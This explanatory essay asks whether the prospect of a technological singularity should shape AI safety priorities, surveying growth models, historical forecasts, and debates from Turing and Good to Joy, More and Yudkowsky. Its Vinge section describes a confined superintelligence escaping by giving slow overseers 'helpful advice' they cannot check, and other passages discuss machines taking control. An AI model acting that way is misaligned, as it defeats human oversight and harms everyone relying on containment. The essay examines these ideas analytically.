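# Should the prospect of a technological singularity shape AI safety priorities?

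## What a singularity is and how it could change safety priorities

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes so fast, or the agents driving it so capable, that earlier ways of predicting the future fail. In most versions of the idea, people build artificial intelligence (AI) that matches human researchers, the AI helps to build better AI, and years of progress happen in months. Some futurists want this to happen soon, and others expect it to end in catastrophe. Sceptics think it is too unlikely to guide current decisions.

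AI safety priorities are the decisions that governments, companies, charities and researchers make about how much effort to put into preventing harm from AI, how soon, and into which kinds of work. Belief in a singularity has already changed some of these priorities. The philosopher Thorstad (2024), a critic of the singularity hypothesis, argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this belief helped shift charitable giving away from global health and development aid and towards preventing catastrophe from self-improving AI.

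### Three claims under one name

People use the word "singularity" for at least three different claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, distinguished them in a 2007 blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the research organisation he founded. Each claim has a modest and a strong form.

- Accelerating change: technology feeds on itself, so the coming decades will bring more change than past experience suggests. In the strong form, progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, and forecasters can read off the dates of future inventions. Yudkowsky lists the inventor Ray Kurzweil as an advocate.
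- The event horizon: minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction. In the strong form, nobody can predict anything beyond that point, because foreseeing what a smarter mind will do takes a mind just as smart. This was the original meaning, from the novelist Vernor Vinge.
- The intelligence explosion: intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence closes a loop. In the strong form, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction gone critical. The statistician I. J. Good described this version in the 1960s.

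The modest forms support one another, but the strong forms conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who extends Moore's law, the long-running doubling of computer hardware's capacity about every two years, to 2099. This person assumes that smarter-than-human machines will arrive along the way and will neither speed up the trend nor make it unpredictable.

Of the three ideas, the intelligence explosion bears most directly on safety work, because it concerns how long people would have to react and how capable the systems would be by then. Accelerating change mostly means that developments arrive sooner. A planner who trusts smooth curves can track them, anticipate problems and prepare. The strong event-horizon claim poses a problem for any safety plan, because if nobody can say anything about a world with smarter minds in it, nobody can say which precautions would help there. The modest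 version is a reason to favour precautions that would work in many different futures.

Prominent people still use the word loosely. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes Altman saying in July 2026 that "we're now, like, in the singularity", which he expected to be "hugely positive". In October, the Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) published a lecture in *Import AI 477* in which he told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun. He meant that AI was speeding up science and technology so much that people would struggle to keep up. That could be true without an explosion in Yudkowsky's strong sense.

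Even "intelligence explosion" has a weaker and a stronger meaning. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use it for a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. (R&D is research and development.) Recursive self-improvement would drive this acceleration, with each AI system helping to make a more capable successor, with or without human help. Thorstad disputes the stronger claim that accelerating growth will continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human and control humanity's future. Such machines would be superintelligent, meaning far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A reader can accept all of Thorstad's objections and still think the weaker event is likely enough to plan for.

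### The shape of the curve

Much of the argument is about growth rates. Suppose a quantity, perhaps the amount of research AI systems do in a month, starts at 1 and doubles in the first 12 months. Under linear growth, it gains another 1 every 12 months. Under exponential growth, it grows by the same percentage each period, so it keeps doubling every 12 months. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises as the quantity rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. In the simplest case, each takes half as long, so the doublings take 12 months, then 6, then 3, then 1.5. The sum 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … never passes 24, so infinitely many doublings fit within 24 months.

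| Month | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 2.5 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 21 | 2.75 | 3.36 | 8 |
| 22.5 | 2.88 | 3.67 | 16 |
| 24 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |

At month 6 the hyperbolic curve is the lowest of the three. It reaches a thousandfold increase less than a day before the 24 months are up, whereas the exponential curve takes about ten years. If growth is hyperbolic, someone who waits until the numbers look alarming will therefore have little time left, and most of the growth will still be ahead.

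The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the equation that covers all three shapes: dA/dt = kA^p, where A is the quantity, dA/dt is its speed of growth and k is a constant. If p is 0, growth is linear. If p is 1, it is exponential, and for any p above 1 it is hyperbolic and reaches infinity at a finite date. (The example in the table has p = 2.)

Ord explains why doublings would get shorter by retelling a 1985 scenario from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, in which AI systems take over the research that keeps computers getting faster. Each doubling of computer speed would then double the speed of the researchers and halve the wait for the next doubling. If the first doubling took two years, the whole infinite series would take four years.

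Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Intelligence or efficiency may have a ceiling, and he adds that each cycle of improvement takes time, since someone or something has to design, train and test the next system. If that time cannot fall below some minimum, only finitely many cycles fit before any given date, so the curve stays finite however large the gain from each cycle. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) likewise shows that, in its model, any fixed delay before new systems join the research keeps growth from reaching infinity in finite time.

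This rules out the mathematical singularity but not the practical problem, because growth with a fixed loop time can still outpace every exponential. If a curve has already risen a thousandfold, it hardly matters for safety whether it would have reached infinity at month 24. Safety depends on how far the curve rises before it levels off, which is the point Thorstad challenges most strongly. In one model he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. Thorstad objects that rapid growth often slows down, so anyone who relies on such a model needs to argue that the pace will last.

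### A singularity that did not happen

The standard cautionary tale is a model of world population that the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published in 1960. As Willms recounts in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, they fitted it to 24 population estimates from the start of the Christian era to 1958. Their curve was a hyperbola, N = C/(t₀ − t), where N is population, t is the year and C is a constant. The best value for t₀, the year in which population becomes infinite, was 2026.87, which *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* converts to 13 November 2026.

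That day has passed. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) put the population at about 8.3 billion in October. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day had always been a joke. The date was von Foerster's birthday, and the 1960 paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way.

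The curve worked for three decades after publication, then failed badly. On such a hyperbola, population doubles each time the years left before the singularity halve. From roughly 3 billion in 1960, with 67 years to go, that means about 6 billion by 1993, 12 billion by 2010 and 24 billion by 2018. The first doubling more or less happened. Willms finds population still above the predicted level in 1994, while a historian whom Gibbs interviewed dates the first loss of accuracy to about 1993.

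The population forecast failed because the feedback loop behind it broke. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes how more people produced more technology, which in turn supported more people, until people chose to have fewer children and population growth slowed. Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with von Foerster, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that he expected social, biological or ecological limits to take effect and wanted people to act before they did. Thorstad takes the episode as a warning against projecting rapid growth forward, and it is a good one, because the curve fit nearly two thousand years of data but did not hold for the next seventy. But Alexander also points out that AI might restore the loop by turning money into researchers, with no need to wait for children to grow up. The population curve cannot show whether that loop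 would hold, so one has to examine AI research itself.

### From a singularity to a priority

Suppose an explosion is possible. Nothing yet follows about what anyone should do. The case for more safety work now needs four links:

1. AI progress accelerates sharply.
2. The result is dangerous.
3. Once the acceleration starts, little time remains to respond.
4. People can do useful work beforehand.

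Chan and colleagues think all four are plausible enough to act on, though they report doubts. Acceleration has to overcome several obstacles. New ideas get harder to find, experiments use scarce computing power and data, some tasks are hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more. If these obstacles prevent acceleration, AI may still become dangerous, but more slowly, and people will have a better chance to notice and correct mistakes. Safety work would then need reasons that don't depend on a singularity, and donors who moved money to it because they expected one would have to weigh it again against other causes, such as malaria nets.

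Faster progress is not dangerous in itself. It could bring medical cures years or decades early, and if the systems were reliably benign, every month of delay would be a loss. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the argument for risk depends on the assumption that superintelligence does not imply benevolence, whereas a Kantian tradition in ethics holds that better reasoning brings better morals. The best-known worry is a failure of alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. At worst, such a failure could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Chan and colleagues also describe dangers that perfect alignment would not remove and might make worse. A state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, or a small group with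 private access to the best systems could overwhelm the institutions meant to check it.

The explosion matters to safety priorities especially because it would leave little time to respond. Ord argues that recursive self-improvement would probably speed up the creation of risks more than the work that reduces them, and that bigger jumps between models would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful ones. Chan and colleagues give the example that AI could accelerate the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture each dose of vaccine and give it to a patient. In computer security, defence might keep pace with attack, since both run at machine speed. AI could also accelerate safety research, and systems might become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before they do so in general, which would give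 more warning. If there turns out to be plenty of time, much of the safety work can wait until researchers can study the dangerous systems directly, and good monitoring would be more useful than early guesses.

The last link is whether preparation helps. Chan and colleagues argue that it does for safeguards such as laws, institutions and physical defences. These often take years to build, so a government that waited for the dangerous capabilities to appear before starting would finish too late. It is less clear that early technical research helps, because nobody can test a method on systems that do not yet exist, and early work may address the wrong design. If the other three links hold but no amount of early research helps, the sensible response would be to slow the loop down or keep it from starting. That also requires preparation, so this link fails completely only if neither research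 nor restraint can work.

### How much, how soon, and which kinds

The links bear on three separate decisions, and people who argue about "taking the singularity seriously" often have different ones in mind.

How much to spend depends on the probability of the whole chain and on the stakes. Someone who gives each of the four links even odds, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets a total probability of about 6 per cent. Although that makes the outcome unlikely, it is a very high risk of human extinction. Müller makes a more limited argument that a singularity is worth discussing even for people who think it very unlikely, because they might be wrong and the impact would be so large. But discussion takes few resources, and this reasoning does not show how many researchers or dollars the problem deserves. The precautionary principle, which holds that a plausible threat of grave or irreversible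 harm justifies protective action before anyone has proved the harm, does not set a budget either. It is also harder to apply when delay also harms people, such as patients who die waiting for a cure.

How soon a safety project needs to start depends on how long it takes compared with how long an intelligence explosion would last. If an explosion would take two years and a new law takes five years to pass and enforce, work on the law has to begin before the explosion does, while a safety test that takes two weeks to design can wait. A project could become much less urgent if someone found a faster way to do it, even if the probability of an explosion stayed the same.

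The choice of safety work depends on where a person thinks the problem lies. People who fear uncontrollable machines have reason to favor alignment research and close monitoring, while those who fear the machines' owners have reason to favor legal limits on power. Anyone unsure whether progress is accelerating should want measurements from inside the AI companies, which hold most of the relevant data. Ord lists possible restrictions, including monthly speed limits on capability gains, enforced pauses at set levels and bans on some forms of recursive self-improvement. These would appeal most to people who accept the danger and doubt that safety research can keep up.

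## 1951–2005: Hopeful and fearful forecasts

The people who first predicted an intelligence explosion had no capable AI systems to study and no safety researchers to fund. They could only ask whether machines that could cause one would be built, whether anyone could prevent it, and whether anyone should try. By 2000, the best-known optimist and the best-known pessimist agreed that the machines were coming but disagreed about whether anyone could or should stop them.

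### Turing's warning and Good's condition

*Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*, questioned the common view that nobody can make a machine think. Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, wanted to build machines that learn from experience. He expected that once this method had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Because machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, he thought people should expect them to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, dates the idea of a rapid machine takeover to this talk.

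Turing also mentioned a safeguard that year. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes his remark that even if we could keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, we would feel greatly humbled as a species.

I. J. Good turned the worry into an argument in 1965. As Vinge (1993) quotes it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, it runs roughly like this:

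1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

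Good's definition guarantees step 3 but not step 4. A machine that is better than people at design will produce something better than people could. How much better, and how long the next improvement takes, depends on how hard the design problems become, which the definition doesn't specify. Later critics focused on this gap.

The condition in step 5 requires honesty as well as obedience. Good expected the machine itself to explain how to control it, so people would depend on its honesty when they were least able to check its answers. If he was right, the most urgent safety work is making the first such machine docile, and people must finish that work before they switch the machine on. Muehlhauser finds a need for human-friendly goals in an earlier paper by Good, from 1959.

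organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* includes Good's claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. The page reproduces his famous passage but, as is common, omits the condition that the machine be docile. Without that condition, his argument is simply a reason to build the machine faster.

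### Vinge on why nobody could stop it

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician as well as a novelist, thought that Good had grasped the runaway and ignored its most disturbing consequences. A machine of that sort would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. In his 1993 essay, written for a symposium that NASA sponsored, he described four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Engineers build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
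- A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a superhuman entity.
- Links between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

Every route except the biological one depends largely on hardware, and Vinge based his forecast on the steady improvement of hardware over the previous few decades. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Because enthusiasts had been making similar promises for thirty years, he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

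If he was wrong, he expected hardware performance to begin levelling off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work behind it. He also knew that it was uncertain how much computing power would match the brain's. At a 1992 workshop, most participants thought that computers would reach that level in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons did far more computing than anyone had assumed. If they were right, the computers of the day could have been ten orders of magnitude short of the brain's power.

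Vinge thought the work would continue even if every government feared it. He argued that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets there first. This argument is strongest when many groups can build the technology and nobody can see who is doing so. Vinge did not consider whether inspections could reveal who was building it.

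Vinge also rejected two safeguards. One was the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to confine superhuman machines and use only their results. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. The prisoner could plan for ten years in about five minutes of the masters' time, and could surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom. The example assumes that the masters act on advice they can't check. A mathematical proof, which a slower mind can verify, would give the prisoner less opportunity to escape, but much of what people would want from such a machine is harder to check than a proof.

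The other safeguard was to build rules into the machine's mind, like the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would also make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one. He expected competition to favour the dangerous version, but he gave no evidence for the size of the handicap. If it were small, or if buyers preferred obedient machines, competition would do less harm.

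That left the "initial conditions". Since people would start the singularity, they might be able to nudge it in a better direction. Vinge recommended more work on intelligence amplification, meaning tools that make people and computers smarter together. One of his suggestions was to hold chess tournaments for mixed human and computer teams. He had hoped that this approach would prove clearly safer than AI, but ended up unsure. Amplified individuals could form a sinister elite, and a machine designed from scratch might be kinder than humans, who evolved through millions of years of deadly competition.

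Some readers disputed his claim that what lay beyond the singularity was unknowable. A contributor to *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* argued that people might predict some simple things about posthuman behaviour without understanding posthuman thoughts, much as ants can predict some of what humans do.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Ray Kurzweil (2001) treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. Each stage produces better methods for building the next, so progress speeds up. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also invest more in it, which speeds it up further. Any single approach follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. When one approach nears its limit, engineers move to another and the overall trend continues.

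His main evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, covering five kinds of hardware from electromechanical machines to integrated circuits. It showed how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. That number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

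Kurzweil's mathematical model has two main quantities. V is the computing speed that a fixed sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that speed is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to speed:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then let spending on computing, N, grow exponentially, so that dW/dt = c₂NV. The percentage growth rate of W then rises with N, which he called double exponential growth. (The solution he printed has the square of time in the exponent, which grows more slowly than his equations imply, but the formula he fitted to the data is a true double exponential.) Doubling times keep shrinking, as they do in hyperbolic growth, but the curve does not reach infinity at any finite date. Kurzweil accepted this. By "singularity" he meant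 a period of change so fast that people without enhancements could not follow it.

He based his forecasts on the curve. He estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, assuming 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and each connection performing 200 calculations per second. By his formula, $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023, and the equivalent of all human brains around 2049. He also argued that the pace of progress was doubling every decade. Over ten decades, that would amount to 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or about 20,000 years of progress at the 2000 rate.

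Kurzweil acknowledged that hardware alone would not produce intelligence. He thought the most compelling way to get the software was to scan a brain, eventually with billions of blood-cell-sized robots travelling through its capillaries, and copy its design. He also expected computers to be reading and modelling the world's literature by the 2010s, which is much closer to how today's language models were developed.

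Like Turing, Kurzweil expected people to lose control of the machines. He wrote that progress would "literally get out of our control" and dispel the illusion that people had a hand on the plug. This did not alarm him, because he expected people to merge with the machines and civilisation to remain human. Safety would then depend on when the merger happened, and he expects human-level AI by 2029 but direct links between brains and computers only in the 2030s. For at least some years, people would live alongside machines that matched or surpassed them, without having merged with them.

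### How the dates have held up

| Forecast | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good (1965): an ultraintelligent machine, more probable than not | by 2000 | missed |
| Vinge (1993): the means to create superhuman intelligence | within thirty years, with a window of 2005–2030 | human era not over by 2023; window still open |
| Kurzweil (2001): a brain's worth of computing for $1,000 | about 2023 | apparently late |
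| Kurzweil (1999): human-level AI | 2029 | unchanged |
| Kurzweil (2024): a year of life expectancy gained for each year lived | 2029 | moved to 2032 |
| Kurzweil (2005): the singularity | 2045 | unchanged |

Kurzweil's 2001 formula implies that the computing a dollar buys would grow about 10¹⁸-fold between 1939 and 2025. In a March 2025 talk in Barcelona, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, he put the actual gain at 75 quadrillion-fold (7.5 × 10¹⁶), about a fourteenth of the forecast. The comparison is rough because it starts from a single 1939 machine, but the forecast growth is so fast that a fourteenfold shortfall amounts to a delay of only three or four years. He had also expected a new kind of hardware, probably three-dimensional circuits, to replace the integrated circuit by 2019. In 2025 his list of technologies still ended with integrated circuits.

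His forecast for ageing has slipped more visibly. "Longevity escape velocity" is the point at which medical progress adds at least a year of life expectancy for every year that passes. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical study of his predictions, reports that in 2024 he still dated it to 2029. By March 2025 he was saying 2032, and he repeated that date in 2026. *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (Gefen, 2026) reports that scientists are intrigued but far from convinced.

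Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2029, has held up much better. He recalls that in 2000 several hundred experts met at Stanford to discuss his forecast, and that about 80 per cent agreed human-level AI would come but expected it to take a hundred years. When he discussed his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, with Science Friday, the interviewer asked whether 2029 might be too late. Kurzweil kept the date but said human-level AI would probably arrive sooner. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes an interview in which he expected the systems of 2026 to remind people of human-level AI without convincing them. According to the Hungarian news report *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, from itmania.hu, he still held to both 2029 and 2045 in September 2026.

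The economist John Quiggin disagrees. In *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), he republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and compared superhuman AI to fusion power, which is forever twenty years away. The comparison does not fit Kurzweil, who predicted in 2005 that the singularity would come in 2045 and has kept that date. However, the increase in intelligence he predicts has changed. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes Kurzweil as saying that people would multiply their intelligence a billionfold by 2045. In the Barcelona talk, he said a millionfold and called the date conservative.

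Admirers of Ray Kurzweil like to cite an overall score for his predictions, such as the 86 per cent accuracy reported in *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future* by Peter Diamandis (2026), a friend who founded Singularity University with him. Even a good record of predicting the spread of gadgets would be little help to a safety planner in judging whether people can control a superintelligence.

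Kurzweil's views on safety have changed little. He titled a 2023 essay *Don't delay AI development for large language models*. In Barcelona he said that the risks were real and that he was "not totally optimistic", since powerful states could use AI to control people. But he thought people were taking the risks seriously, and that AI would also strengthen their defences. When the interviewer asked whether humans would lose control, he answered that information was becoming more positive and that people had overcome earlier concerns. His main example was that AI systems make things up less often. A drop in such mistakes is weak evidence about whether a system more capable than its overseers would accept their orders.

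Kurzweil also doesn't expect a "hard takeoff", the sudden jump to superintelligence that worries most safety researchers. When Diamandis asked him in October 2024 whether self-improving AI would cause an intelligence explosion and a hard takeoff, he said no. He expects progress to keep accelerating exponentially, without everything happening at once.

### Joy's case for giving up dangerous research

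In 1998 Kurzweil met Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, in a hotel bar. Their conversation set off the best-known argument of the period. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), published in *Wired*, took Kurzweil's forecasts seriously but drew the opposite conclusion. Joy had expected progress in computer chips to slow around 2010. Advances in molecular electronics changed his mind, and he now thought that by 2030 people could probably build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough for an intelligent robot.

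Joy worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building devices from individual atoms and molecules) because their products might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, a self-copying robot or microbe can become many. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities, but Joy feared that these technologies would need only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. Companies were also developing them for profit, so governments could not simply confine the work to military laboratories.

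Joy considered other ways out. He thought colonising space would leave most people behind, and those who went might take the danger with them. Drexler had suggested a defensive shield of tiny machines, a kind of immune system for the living world, but Joy thought it could attack the life it was meant to protect. He concluded that the only realistic option was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

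Joy cited biological weapons as a precedent for his proposal. The United States gave them up unilaterally because it recognised that they took enormous effort to create but would then be easy for others to copy. An international ban followed in 1972, and one on chemical weapons in 1993. Joy admitted that his own proposal would be harder to enforce. Inspectors would have to examine commercial laboratories and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, with some loss of privacy and trade secrets, and scientists would need the courage to report violations. He also described how attempts to put nuclear technology under international control failed after 1945. The biological precedent shows that states can give up a weapon, but giving up a profitable industry would demand much more of them.

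Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Kurzweil's figure allows for a risk of almost 50 per cent, so he and Joy can't have disagreed mainly about the size of the danger. Even a risk that large supports restraint only if restraint would reduce it.

### What restraint would cost

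In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) says that he often defended Joy against people who thought the technologies were impossible, but he objected to giving up whole fields. He argued that nanotechnology was the result of a general trend towards smaller devices that many unconnected projects were pursuing, so there was no single effort to stop. He thought a ban would drive the work underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people, such as terrorists. It would also abandon millions of people with cancer and other diseases who were waiting for treatments.

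He favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, which bans particular dangerous designs and leaves the rest of the field alone. One proposal forbade machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. Another required any self-copying machine to get its instructions from a secure central server, so that operators could refuse to send them. Regulators, police surveillance and technical defences would deal with the remaining dangers. Neither proposal had an obvious equivalent for superintelligent AI, because nobody had identified a single component that made AI dangerous and that designers could leave out.

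Kurzweil offered computer viruses, which also copy themselves, as a test case. Defences had kept the damage below a tenth of one per cent of the benefits of computers and networks. He anticipated the objection that computer viruses don't kill people, and replied that society would respond far more intensely to a lethal threat. He may be right, but antivirus software improved because people survived each outbreak and could study it, which would be impossible after an attack that killed everyone.

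Max More, a philosopher at the Extropy Institute, which promoted the use of technology to overcome human limits, went further. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he put the chance of worldwide relinquishment at practically zero. He argued that partial relinquishment would be worse than none, since it would disarm the responsible and leave the technology to the hateful. He therefore wanted open societies to speed up development, as did Yudkowsky, who then hoped to hasten the singularity. Alongside faster development, More wanted safety work, including more thought about how to limit a runaway superintelligence.

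More also argued that relinquishment would let ageing and disease go on killing people, and he held anyone who delayed the cures partly responsible for those deaths. Even if relinquishment improved humanity's odds of survival, he would not necessarily choose it, because he valued knowledge and progress above mere survival. This part of his dispute with Joy was about values, so forecasts could not have settled it.

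In 2004 More turned these views into a rule for policy. *The Proactionary Principle* draws on a summit at which Kurzweil was also a keynote participant, and offers an alternative to the precautionary principle. More complained that precaution assumes the worst about new technology, ignores the harm that restrictions do, and makes innovators prove that their work is safe. Under his own principle, people who want a restriction have to justify it. They should count the benefits it would forgo, deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones, and restrict an activity only when the possible harm is both severe and reasonably probable. In a later version, *THE PROACTIONARY PRINCIPLE*, he added a trigger to make decision makers revisit each decision after conditions change.

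More's criteria conflict when applied to a singularity. By some of them, the threat belonged near the bottom of the list because it was hypothetical, uncertain and, in 2004, distant. But More also gave priority to irreversible harms, such as human extinction, and to the measures with the highest expected value. Even a small chance of preventing extinction could outweigh many smaller, surer benefits. He gave less weight to harms that people could adapt to, but that discount would not apply to extinction.

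In *Knowing and acting*, Holbrook and Briggle (2013) describe the two principles as a choice between acting first and fixing problems along the way, or resolving them beforehand. They suggest that people's preference often depends on whether they stand to receive the benefits or the harms. Learning by acting, as More recommended, works for technologies whose accidents leave people able to try again, but Joy feared that an accident with a self-copying machine might not.

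## 2000–2014: The intelligence explosion as an argument for safety work

Max More argued for speeding up technology, and Yudkowsky tried to do it. In July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The organisation, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, says its original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had decided that his original plan would have killed everyone.

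By 2014 the intelligence explosion had become a leading argument for safety research. Good had mentioned the need for a docile machine in half a sentence. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated docility as the main problem and argued that people would have to solve it before the explosion began.

### Why the Singularity Institute changed its aim

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed building a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could repeatedly redesign itself, using the intelligence gained each time to make further improvements. His target date was 2010, preferably 2005. He was in a hurry because he thought nanotechnological weapons might wipe out humanity, and he wanted a superintelligence in place first to prevent that. He planned to save time by having volunteers write the core software in the open and companies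 build an industry around it. He also wanted his supporters to be ready to oppose or evade AI regulation.

The plan to rush was therefore already a plan to prevent extinction, but Yudkowsky had left AI itself off his list of dangers. He explains why in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of several essays about his own mistakes on the website Read the Sequences. In 1997 he had reasoned roughly like this:

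1. Life may or may not have a meaning.
2. If it has none, no action is better than any other, so that possibility gives nobody a reason to hold back.
3. If it has one, people have failed to discover it, and a superintelligence could probably succeed.
4. Building a superintelligence is therefore the right thing to do.

When people objected that the machine might exterminate humanity, he answered that it would do so only if extermination were right. He assumed that any mind clever enough to work out what is right would feel bound to do it.

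He dropped that assumption after generalising the idea of intelligence. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, another essay on the same site, he recalls comparing human intelligence with natural selection and with a device in a story he was writing, which forced a chosen outcome to happen without thinking. All three steer the future into a narrow range of possibilities, and he called anything that does this an optimisation process. The AI he had in mind would contain a model that predicts the results of each possible action and a utility function that scores those results. A better model helps the AI reach high scores but doesn't change which results score highly. Yudkowsky concluded that his 1997 design would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

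This reasoning refutes the claim that intelligence guarantees benevolence. It doesn't show how often intelligent machines would lack benevolence in practice, because developers might find it easy to give a machine decent goals. But the plan had relied on the guarantee, and without it, finishing sooner meant having less time to get the goals right.

The institute changed more gradually than this story suggests. In 2001 it announced that it was studying "Friendly AI", meaning AI with benevolent goals, and that its long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" (Foresight Institute, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*). *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described how to design such goals. The institute's tax forms for 2000 to 2006 gave its mission as creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" (quoted in Timelines, *Timeline of Machine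 Intelligence Research Institute*). At this stage friendliness was a precaution added to the old plan, and Yudkowsky still intended to start programming as soon as he had the money.

He dates the real break to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he recalls realising that he should not go ahead with building the machine until he knew "positively that the ground is safe". He wrote this account about six years later and admits that others have corrected his memory of the period. However, there is earlier evidence of the change in a December 2004 message to a mailing list, where Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that he had been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences.

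Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected to the new plan in the comments on the 2008 post. He thought that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected solving it to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so the careful project would lose the race. Another reader replied that there was no point in arriving first unless the plan led to a good outcome. The reply is right about a project that would otherwise build a dangerous machine itself, but that project's restraint would not stop a rival from building one.

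The Singularity Institute still saw promise in an intelligence explosion. In its 2011 case for support, it said that self-improving machines could bring "unprecedented well-being" if their goals were stable and beneficial. By 2013 its official mission was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence had a positive impact, and it would build such a machine itself only "as necessary".

### The cost of delay and the cost of extinction

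Even if Yudkowsky was right about the danger, the case for caution still had to justify the delay. More had counted the deaths that earlier cures would have prevented. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that delay would cause a vastly greater loss, but that safety should still come first.

Bostrom started from the energy that stars give off while nobody uses it. An advanced civilisation could use that energy to support people living good lives, so every year before it spreads through space is a loss. He estimated the loss from three numbers:

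- The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars.
- With technology that engineers had already outlined, each star could power about 10⁴² computing operations per second.
- Simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second.

Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives 10³⁸ minds running at once. If each life lasts a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ lives per second. For readers who doubt that a computer could host a person, Bostrom also calculated the loss assuming 10¹⁰ biological humans around each star, which is still more than ten trillion lives per second.

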